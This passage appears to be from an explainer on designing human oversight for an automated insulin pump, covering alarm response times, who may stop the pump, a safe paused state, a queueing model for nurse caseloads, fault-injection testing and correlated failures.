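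| How soon must someone notice? | An alarm sounds within 10 minutes of the fault, and a nurse opens the case within another 10 | Engineers feed false readings to test pumps at random times, including at night |
| Who may stop it? | The patient or any nurse on duty, without asking permission | Patients and nurses each stop a test pump, and patients do so with the network down |
| How long does stopping take? | No more than one minute from the command | Engineers time the pump over a weak connection |
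| How many cases can one person handle? | Two nurses share no more than 144 patients | In a simulated shift, no more than 1% of alarms wait over 10 minutes |

The sensor reading alone would look normal, so the screen also needs to show the finger-prick reading and the usual doses. The alarm should compare them too, because a nurse can't watch 144 screens.

The company also has to define a safe state. People with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin, so switching the pump off would create another danger. The stop command could instead make the pump pause insulin for a limited time and then return to a fixed rate that a doctor has set. The pump would tell the patient what had happened and when to take sugar.

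The limit on patients comes from a standard queueing model. If each patient sets off an alarm every two days on average, 144 patients produce three alarms an hour. If each alarm takes an average of eight minutes to handle and two nurses share the work, about 0.9% of alarms wait more than 10 minutes. If one nurse works alone with 72 patients, the number of patients per nurse is the same, but about 7% of alarms wait that long. A rule that set only the number of patients per nurse would not account for this difference.

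The company could test the whole arrangement by hiding simulated faults among ordinary cases during practice shifts. If nurses deal with all 59 faults in time, the company can be 95% confident that they would deal with at least 95% of such faults. It should spread the faults over many nurses, since 59 successes by one excellent nurse would tell the company little about the others.

The queueing figures assume that alarms are unrelated. A bad software update could set off all 144 at once, and two nurses would need more than nine hours to work through them. The pump has to enter its safe state automatically in that case, and the company should not count the nurses as a safeguard against it.
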